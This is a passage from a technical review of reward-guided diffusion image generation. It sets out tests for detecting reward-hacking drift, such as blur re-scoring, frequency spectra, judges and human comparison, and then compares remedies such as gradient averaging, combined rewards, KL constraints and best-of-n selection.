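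The evaluators answered separate questions about aesthetics, prompt match and quality, which included artifacts and distortions. Another model that Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore beat the original on aesthetics in 72.6% of comparisons, although its image quality had suffered. A single question about overall preference could have hidden that loss.

In *ROCM* (2025), which trains fast image generators on several rewards, human preference rose and then fell as the penalty for departing from the original model weakened. This supports using human preference to decide when to stop a sweep.

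For guidance, raters can compare the image pairs from the scale sweep, shown without labels and in random left-right order. They need to view the images at full size because shrinking them can hide grain.

### Re-scoring after a small change

A pattern that depends on exact pixel values should lose its effect after a slight blur, a small resize or JPEG compression, while a better composition should keep its advantage. The share of the gain that survives a change T is

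[r(T(guided)) − r(T(unguided))] / [r(guided) − r(unguided)]

Suppose guidance raises the reward by 2.0, but by only 0.5 after the guided and unguided images are both blurred, so a quarter of the gain remains. If best-of-n images with the same target score keep 90% of their gain after blurring, most of the guided gain is probably fragile. If they also keep only a quarter, the reward depends on detail that blurring removes.

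The blur has to be wide enough for the resolution at which the reward scores images. The common CLIP and BLIP rewards shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it. If the image is 1,024 pixels wide, each pixel of the reward's input is about 4.6 image pixels wide, so a blur of one image pixel may change almost nothing.

Re-noising, a stronger version of the test, mixes the finished image with a little noise and then denoises it with the unguided model. Under the earlier Gaussian model, re-noising at a noise level of 0.1 should remove most of a fine-texture shift and leave coarse changes almost intact. Averaging over several noise draws makes the result steadier.

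The closest published evidence comes from research on metrics that rate an image's quality without a reference image. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) compares defences against attacks that raise these metrics' scores, including defences that transform the image before scoring. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) also uses transformations to recover a correct score after an attack. Neither tests guided diffusion, where harmful patterns may withstand transformations better because they have already survived part of the denoising.

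A gain that survives the test isn't necessarily real. Ganz and Elad compared CLIP-JEM with an earlier robust CLIP model that generates images by optimising many randomly altered views at once. The earlier model's images had a higher CLIP similarity (33.4 against 31.7) but a much worse FID (47.6 against 26.7). Ganz and Elad think the altered views made the images match the text closely but look unrealistic. A sampler that uses such views during guidance could also produce patterns that survive blurring.

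### Frequency spectra

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. In natural images, the power of these waves falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Grain adds power at high frequencies, where natural images have little.

Ye, Duan and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods such as direct noise optimisation often raise rewards through high-frequency artifacts. A power spectrum could reveal them, although legitimate fine detail also adds high-frequency power.

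The check subtracts the unguided image from the guided one, averages the power of the difference within each frequency band, and divides by the unguided image's power in that band. If the ratio in the finer bands grows with the guidance scale, that suggests guidance is adding texture. However, if guidance moves the edge of a table by two pixels, the difference contains a sharp line, which raises the ratio in those bands even though neither image has grain. Comparing the power spectra of the two images largely avoids this problem, because moving an object has little effect on an image's power spectrum.

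Adversarial patterns may lie below an image's highest frequencies. An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width, so a reward with that input size should respond mainly to patterns below this limit. An image 1,024 pixels wide can hold up to 512 cycles, so those patterns fall in its lower and middle bands.

For methods that optimise the starting noise, the noise's spectrum is also worth checking. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, restrict the reward's gradient to patterns typical of white Gaussian noise, which has the same average power at every frequency. They report that this prevents reward hacking. A clear departure from a flat spectrum is therefore a warning sign, but no published study appears to have validated either spectrum as a detector of drift in step-by-step guidance.

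Image restoration allows a more direct comparison when the undamaged original is available. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that large gradient scales, such as 1.6, often worsened two standard measures of similarity to the original.

### Vision-language judges

A vision-language model can answer specific questions about faults that a preference score overlooks. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes using such a model as a judge during training. The judge checks single images for unrequested garbled text. To detect a drift toward photorealism when the prompt asks for a cartoon, it compares the image with one from the unchanged base model. In a guidance test, the unguided image from the same noise can serve as the reference.

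*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) reports that text overlays and changes in brightness inflated these judges' scores without altering what the picture showed. Telling the judges to ignore superficial changes only partly helped. A judge is therefore a poor check on guidance that brightens images.

Rare faults are also hard to detect from averages. Suppose a judge picks the clean image in 80% of pairs with one flawed image, and 10% of guided images have a new fault. If the judge guesses on the other pairs, it will favour the unguided image in 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance with 100 pairs. It is more useful to test the judge on a few dozen hand-labelled examples and then look at the individual images it flags.

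Some preference rewards also use a vision-language model as their backbone. *HPSv3* (2025) introduces one and reports less reward hacking when training with it than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. That makes it a reasonable candidate for a held-out reward when the target reward uses CLIP, but the result doesn't show how well it detects damage caused by another reward.

### Choosing among the checks

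The table lists the checks roughly in order of increasing effort. The estimate for human comparison is based on three people viewing each of 100 pairs for half a minute.

| Check | Cost | Failure it can reveal | Evidence from guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency spectra | seconds of computing | grain and repeating patterns | no known validation |
| Re-scoring after blur, resizing or compression | one scoring pass per change | gains that depend on exact pixel values | none known; tested on attacked quality metrics |
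| CLIP-JEM as a held-out reward | one scoring pass | patterns that fool standard CLIP | none known as a check; tested on image editing |
| Vision-language judge | one or more questions per image, plus labelled examples | distorted objects, unrequested text, changes of style | none known; used in training |
| Re-noising and denoising | part of a sampling run per image | fine texture that the model would not produce unaided | no known validation |
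| Blind human comparison | about 2.5 hours of rating | visible damage, or a higher score without a visible improvement | GLIDE and robust classifier guidance |
| R-FID | generating thousands of images | a broad shift away from real photographs | no known validation |

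## Reducing the drift once it is found

The remedies for a failed test address different causes and add very different amounts of computation. The sections below cover them roughly in order, from the least added computation to the most. A fix for adversarial texture may do nothing about a reward's bias, so it helps to use the checks to identify which of the two is the problem.

### Lowering the scale or stopping earlier

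Lowering the guidance scale weakens both overshoot and adversarial patterns, and it requires no extra compute. It is the natural choice if the held-out reward rose and then fell as the scale increased in the sweep, but not if that reward fell from the lowest scale onward.

Methods that optimise the starting noise repeat the whole generation many times, so they can also stop after fewer rounds. *MIRA* notes that, in tests with a darkness reward, stopping early would give a better match with the prompt but a lower reward. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) try two other remedies for fine-tuning but still recommend early stopping, because shortcuts can take over if training runs long enough.

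The number of sampling steps also affects drift, but the direction of the effect depends on the method. With direct noise optimisation, *MIRA* found that the aesthetic score rose steadily with the number of steps, and took this as a sign of reward hacking. One likely reason is that the optimiser also adjusts the noise added at each step, so a longer run gives it more variables it can use to exploit the reward. Step-by-step guidance lacks this extra freedom, and in the face-restoration tests longer runs seemed to make it safer.

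### Averaging the gradient over altered copies

Shen and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and alter the picture it scores. At each denoising step, their sampler computes the clean estimate once, makes randomly altered copies of it, and follows the average gradient. With ten alterations T₁ to T₁₀, the guidance term is

g = (1/10) · Σᵢ ∇ r(Tᵢ(x̂₀(xₜ)))

The alterations are shifts, resizing, colour adjustments and cutouts, which blank out part of the picture. The sampler takes its ordinary step and then adds g times the guidance scale.

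Averaging the reward gradient over ten small shifts of the image reduces the parts that depend on exact pixel values. Suppose a linear reward responds to a checker pattern of single pixels. A shift of one pixel swaps the light and dark squares, so the gradients from odd and even shifts cancel. A gradient that brightens the whole sky stays almost the same under every small shift. If the harmful parts of the ten gradients are unrelated, averaging divides their length by √10, about 3.2, without weakening the part the gradients share.

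Adding random noise to the copies would also smooth the gradient, but Shen and colleagues argue that this would take an impractical number of copies because an image has so many pixels. They support their method by extending their smoothing proof from Gaussian noise to other random perturbations. The proof motivates the method but doesn't cover it, because it assumes perturbations that are independent of the image, and the effect of a shift or cutout depends on what the image contains.

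The most direct evidence comes from their test without a diffusion model. The gradient of the off-the-shelf ResNet-50 had produced nothing recognisable there, but with ten alterations, the colour and shape of the target bird appeared.

In actual sampling, Shen and colleagues tested the averaging only together with a second change, a Polyak step size, which multiplies the gradient g by ‖ε̂‖/‖g‖², where ε̂ is the predicted noise. This makes the push longer when the gradient is weak. They added both changes to FreeDoM and compared the results on 1,000 conditions of each kind for face images, and on text prompts for the ImageNet model:

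| Task and measure | FreeDoM | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faces from segmentation maps: distance to target / FID | 1657.0 / 38.65 | 1575.7 / 33.31 |
| Faces from sketches: distance to target / FID | 34.21 / 52.18 | 30.41 / 41.26 |
| Faces from text: distance to target / FID | 11.17 / 46.13 | 10.72 / 41.25 |
| ImageNet model, text: CLIP-L/14 score | 25.9 | 27.7 |

On faces, the match with the target and the FID both improved, which would not be expected from a purely adversarial gain. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the averaging, and nobody rated the images. The higher CLIP score is weaker evidence because another CLIP model guided the sampling.

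The altered copies add little time because the sampler still runs the large diffusion network only once per step. On one A100 GPU with CLIP-B/16 as the reward, a step took 0.541 seconds without altered copies, 0.571 with ten and 0.625 with thirty. Ten copies add about 6% to the time per step, although a larger reward model would add more.

The alterations must leave the desired property intact. Strong colour changes would weaken a reward for blue skies, and a cutout can hide the one object the prompt specifies. Some harmful patterns also survive the alterations, such as a repeating texture that raises the reward wherever it appears. Shen and colleagues say that adversarial gradients cannot be eliminated completely without training. Another option is to switch to a version of the reward trained to withstand adversarial examples, if one already exists.

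### Combining several rewards

Adding a second reward can reduce the drift if it penalises flaws that the first does not. Suppose each reward's gradient has a shared useful part of length 1 and a harmful part of length 3. If the two harmful parts are at right angles, averaging the gradients leaves the useful part unchanged and reduces the harmful part to 3/√2, or about 2.1. With four such rewards, it falls to 1.5. If the harmful parts are identical, it stays at 3 regardless of the number of rewards. PickScore and HPSv2 may share weaknesses because both are built on CLIP, so combining them is a poor first choice.

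A second reward can correct a bias if it scores what the first one leaves out. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on GenEval, an automatic check that the requested objects appear in the right numbers, colours and positions. Models trained on GenEval alone often produced the right objects with little or no background. GenEval doesn't score backgrounds, but the human-preference reward HPS does so indirectly, and adding it brought back richer scenes and more natural compositions. Reward hacking still occurred with both rewards, but it was milder and started later. The evidence for this is example pictures. GenEval also has no gradient, so a guided sampler would need a differentiable substitute.

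Combining HPSv2 with an object detector did not prevent the structural faults that Hong and colleagues found, because neither reward reliably penalised them.

Each reward also increases less when it is combined with others. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liang and colleagues reached a GenEval score of 0.976 when training on GenEval alone and 0.924 when training on GenEval, CLIP and HPSv2.1 with equal weights. The HPSv2.1 score was 0.364 when trained alone and 0.313 in the combination. The lower scores may partly reflect less reward hacking and partly slower progress, since all runs had 300 training iterations.

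When guidance uses a sum of several rewards, each reward should first be divided by its spread over unguided images, or the one with the largest scale will dominate. The sum can rise even while one of the rewards falls, so the sweep should plot each reward separately. Each additional reward requires another forward and backward pass per step. It also can no longer serve as a held-out reward, so the next test needs one that hasn't been used for guidance.

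### Repeating steps and correcting the clean estimate

Some methods try to bring samples back towards the model's distribution during sampling. One is resampling, also called time travel. After a guided step, the sampler adds enough noise to return to the previous noise level, then repeats the step.

Shen and colleagues justify repeating sampling steps with a lemma that adding the same amount of noise to two different images makes them harder to tell apart. This effect gives little protection against a faint pattern spread over the whole image. In a 256 by 256 colour image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 produces a difference with a Euclidean norm of about 3.5, so an ideal detector could still recognise the change almost every time after noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added. Any removal of the pattern therefore has to come from the denoiser, but each repeated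 step also applies the guidance again.

Resampling can help a sampler reach a difficult target, but each repeat adds computation, and it isn't a reliable cure for drift. Universal Guidance took every step five times in the ImageNet comparison, and FreeDoM took the steps in the middle of the run ten times, but both still occasionally produced misshapen objects.

*Stein Diffusion Guidance* corrects the clean estimates instead. A clean estimate can be an image that the model would never produce, and a reward may score it too highly. The method runs a batch of samples together. Before computing the reward's gradient, it moves their clean estimates towards images that are likely under the model given the current noisy samples, while pushing the estimates apart so that they don't collapse onto each other. It then adds noise to return the corrected estimates to the current noise level and applies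 the guidance there.

| Image task | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Requested class: accuracy / FID | 48.2% / 89.5 | 54.0% / 105.4 |
| Removing blur: LPIPS / FID | 0.326 / 87.2 | 0.246 / 70.0 |
| Raising resolution: LPIPS / FID | 0.315 / 92.0 | 0.228 / 68.9 |

LPIPS measures perceived difference from the original picture, so lower is better. The correction clearly helped restoration, where the damaged picture limits what the result can look like. In the task closest to ordinary reward guidance, accuracy rose but FID got worse, which is the combination to avoid when trying to reduce drift.

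The evidence that the correction reduces inflated rewards comes from experiments on molecules. In these, the method targeted regions with few training examples, where the uncorrected reward model greatly overestimated the samples' rewards. For one target protein, the correction raised the share of new molecules that met all the criteria from 0.03% to 22.7%. Image guidance at a moderate scale stays much closer to the training data, so it stands to benefit less from the correction. The correction lengthened image sampling by 36% and barely changed memory use.

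### Constraining the noise or the image

Direct noise optimisation limits drift by penalising improbable noise. *MIRA* argues that such penalties can't be enough, because two nearly identical noises can lead to very different images, and proposes constraining the distribution of images instead. It measures the difference between distributions with the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the same image.

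The proof uses a toy process. Each step multiplies the current value by a constant θ greater than 1 and adds fresh noise of variance σ². After many steps, the KL divergence between the outputs for two starting values z₁ and z₂ is approximately

(θ² − 1) / (2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)²

Since θ can be arbitrarily large, no single limit holds for every model. But θ is fixed for any particular model, and then the formula supports the opposite conclusion, because halving the distance between the noises cuts the divergence to a quarter. With σ = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the divergence is about 0.001 when θ = 1.1 and reaches 1 only when θ is about 14.

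An optimiser can find noise that passes the statistical checks of the penalty in direct noise optimisation and still exploits the reward, as the grain in the PickScore example suggests. This is a better objection than the fact that real samplers aren't linear. The paper shows pictures that change markedly after a tiny change in the noise, but a different picture isn't necessarily worse, since any two random noises lead to different pictures and both can be realistic. The penalty also doesn't measure the distance from the original noise.

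*MIRA*'s own constraint is also less direct than its argument implies. The method minimises

−r + β · (S₀ − S), with S = Σ σₜ² · ‖s(xₜ)‖²

where s is the score function, the sum runs over the denoising steps, and S₀ is the same sum for the original noise. The paper derives this as an approximate upper bound on the KL divergence. But S₀ stays fixed during the optimisation, so the term acts as a bonus for a larger S and never compares the two images. In the experiments, the method also optimises the noise at every step, which leaves no randomness in the result. Each "distribution" is then a single image, and the KL divergence between two different images is infinite. The constraint has to be judged by its results.

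Those results come from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 45 animal prompts, with each method optimising the reward in its row:

| Target reward | Unguided | Best of 50 | *MIRA* | Direct noise optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.367 | 6.111 | 5.646 | 9.044 |
| HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.321 | 0.285 | 0.287 |
| PickScore | 20.390 | 21.365 | 21.161 | 25.568 |
| Brightness | −0.123 | 0.105 | 0.805 | 0.945 |
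| Darkness | 0.087 | 0.353 | 0.894 | 1.044 |
| Minutes per image | 0.04 | 1.64 | 5 | 5 |

*MIRA* stayed much closer to the unguided images than direct noise optimisation did. Its CMMD, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, was 0.063, compared with 0.281. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred *MIRA*'s images 80.3% of the time when the aesthetic score was the target, but only 55.75% of the time on the larger model SDXL with HPSv2 as the target.

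But its aesthetic score rose by only 0.28, against 3.68 for direct noise optimisation. Images that have changed so little have had less opportunity to drift. A fair test would compare the images when direct noise optimisation reaches the same aesthetic score, 5.646, but the paper doesn't report one.

For the three learned rewards, choosing the best of 50 ordinary images raised the score more than *MIRA* did, in a third of the time. The constraint looks more useful for brightness and darkness, where *MIRA* went much further than selection did. It may therefore suit properties that the model seldom produces on its own, though it takes about 125 times as long as generating an ordinary image.

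### Whether a KL penalty only delays the problem

Evidence from fine-tuning supports comparing methods at equal reward. Researchers often add a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. Liang and colleagues found that this penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking once they reached comparable rewards. They report this as a qualitative observation.

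Theory makes the finding plausible, because the distribution that best balances average reward against KL divergence is the tilted distribution, and a stronger KL penalty only lowers λ. If the reward overrates plain backgrounds, a smaller λ produces fewer of them, but also less of everything else the reward measures. In guidance, the denoiser already pulls samples towards the model's distribution, so an additional penalty could act much like a lower guidance scale.

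The finding may not carry over to adversarial texture, though. The hacking that Liang and colleagues describe consists mainly of recurring styles, colours and missing backgrounds, and their training never followed the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels. Suppose one unguided image in 20 has a plain background. Giving every image a plain background produces a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0. If a texture appears in one unguided image in a million, adding it to every image produces a divergence of about 13.8. A KL penalty should therefore restrain the texture much more than the plain backgrounds. How well a penalty works in guidance also depends on whether the method can estimate these probabilities for unusual images, which is doubtful for approximations like the one in *MIRA*.

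### Selecting images instead of following gradients

As a remedy, best-of-n removes gradient-made patterns but keeps the reward's biases. It can also still pick an ordinary image with a lucky flaw.

GPT-4o's judgments in *MIRA* suggest that best-of-50 selection is hard to improve on. With the aesthetic score as the target, GPT-4o preferred the selected image to an ordinary one for 25 of the 45 prompts. It preferred *MIRA*'s image to the ordinary one for 27 prompts, and the direct noise optimisation image for 19. The difference between 25 and 27 is far too small to matter. GPT-4o's instructions also discouraged vivid colours and extreme sharpening, which are typical faults of unconstrained optimisation.

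Producing one image this way takes n generations and n reward scores, and the gain flattens as n grows. A gradient-free search over the starting noise can use the candidates more efficiently, because each round starts from the noises that scored well in the previous one. Demon, the gradient-free sampler in the held-out comparison, selects during denoising. Repeated selection can also accumulate biases, so its results need the same tests as those of a guided sampler.

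Another selection method spreads the benefit over the whole batch. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, denoise N samples side by side. At several intermediate steps, the reward scores each sample's clean estimate, and the sampler adds the term

(x̂₀ of the best sample − x̂₀ of this sample) / σₜ²

to the score function of every sample. This pulls the others towards the current leader while the leader continues unguided. The sampler computes the clean estimates anyway, so the method needs no extra passes through the diffusion network and no reward gradients.

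Kim and colleagues report that their method gave the best result in 29 of 36 comparisons with best-of-n and particle resampling, which copies promising samples and discards weak ones during the run. When the user wants the whole batch instead of a single image, they report that it achieved 1.3 times the ImageReward score of the latest sample-based guidance method and ran 1.6 times as fast. The zero point of ImageReward is arbitrary, so the ratio of 1.3 has no fixed meaning, and a higher reward doesn't show that the images drifted less.

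The method has risks that ordinary best-of-n avoids. If the reward mis-scores a blurred clean estimate, the guidance pulls the whole batch towards the wrong leader. Kim and colleagues also prove that the guidance term is the limit of an approximation to tilting as λ goes to infinity, so choosing a single leader leaves no λ to moderate the reward's biases. They describe a softer version that weights several samples and restores that control.

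Best-of-n selection can also be combined with gradient guidance. Liang and colleagues trained a network to predict the final reward from noisy latents and used its gradient to guide sampling. On both of their models, generating several guided images and keeping the best gave a higher HPSv2.1 score than either method alone. HPSv2.1 was also the target, so this shows only that the gains from the two methods combine. Still, it suggests a practical compromise of using weak guidance to make the desired property more common and best-of-n to find the clearest examples.

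### Where to start

The table matches each test result to the first remedy worth trying. The scale sweep and the held-out test need repeating after any change, because a remedy that also weakens guidance can look better than it is unless results from before and after the change are compared at the same target reward.

| Result of the tests | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| The held-out reward rises with the scale and then falls | Use the scale near the peak |
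| The held-out reward falls from the lowest scale, and fine texture appears | Check that the gradient passes through the denoiser, then average it over ten altered copies |
| The texture comes mainly from guidance at late steps | Stop guiding earlier |
| Colour or composition is exaggerated, and the target reward levels off or falls | Lower the scale, then try the damping schedule |
| Matched best-of-n images show the same unwanted style or plain backgrounds | Add a reward that penalises that fault, or replace the target reward |
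| Every useful scale damages the images, but some unguided images already have the desired property | Use best-of-n without guidance |
| Every useful scale damages the images, and no unguided image has the property | Find a reward trained on noisy or adversarial images; if none exists, try constrained noise optimisation |
| The target reward hardly changes | Raise the scale before judging drift |
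| Held-out rewards disagree | Compare the images blind before changing anything |
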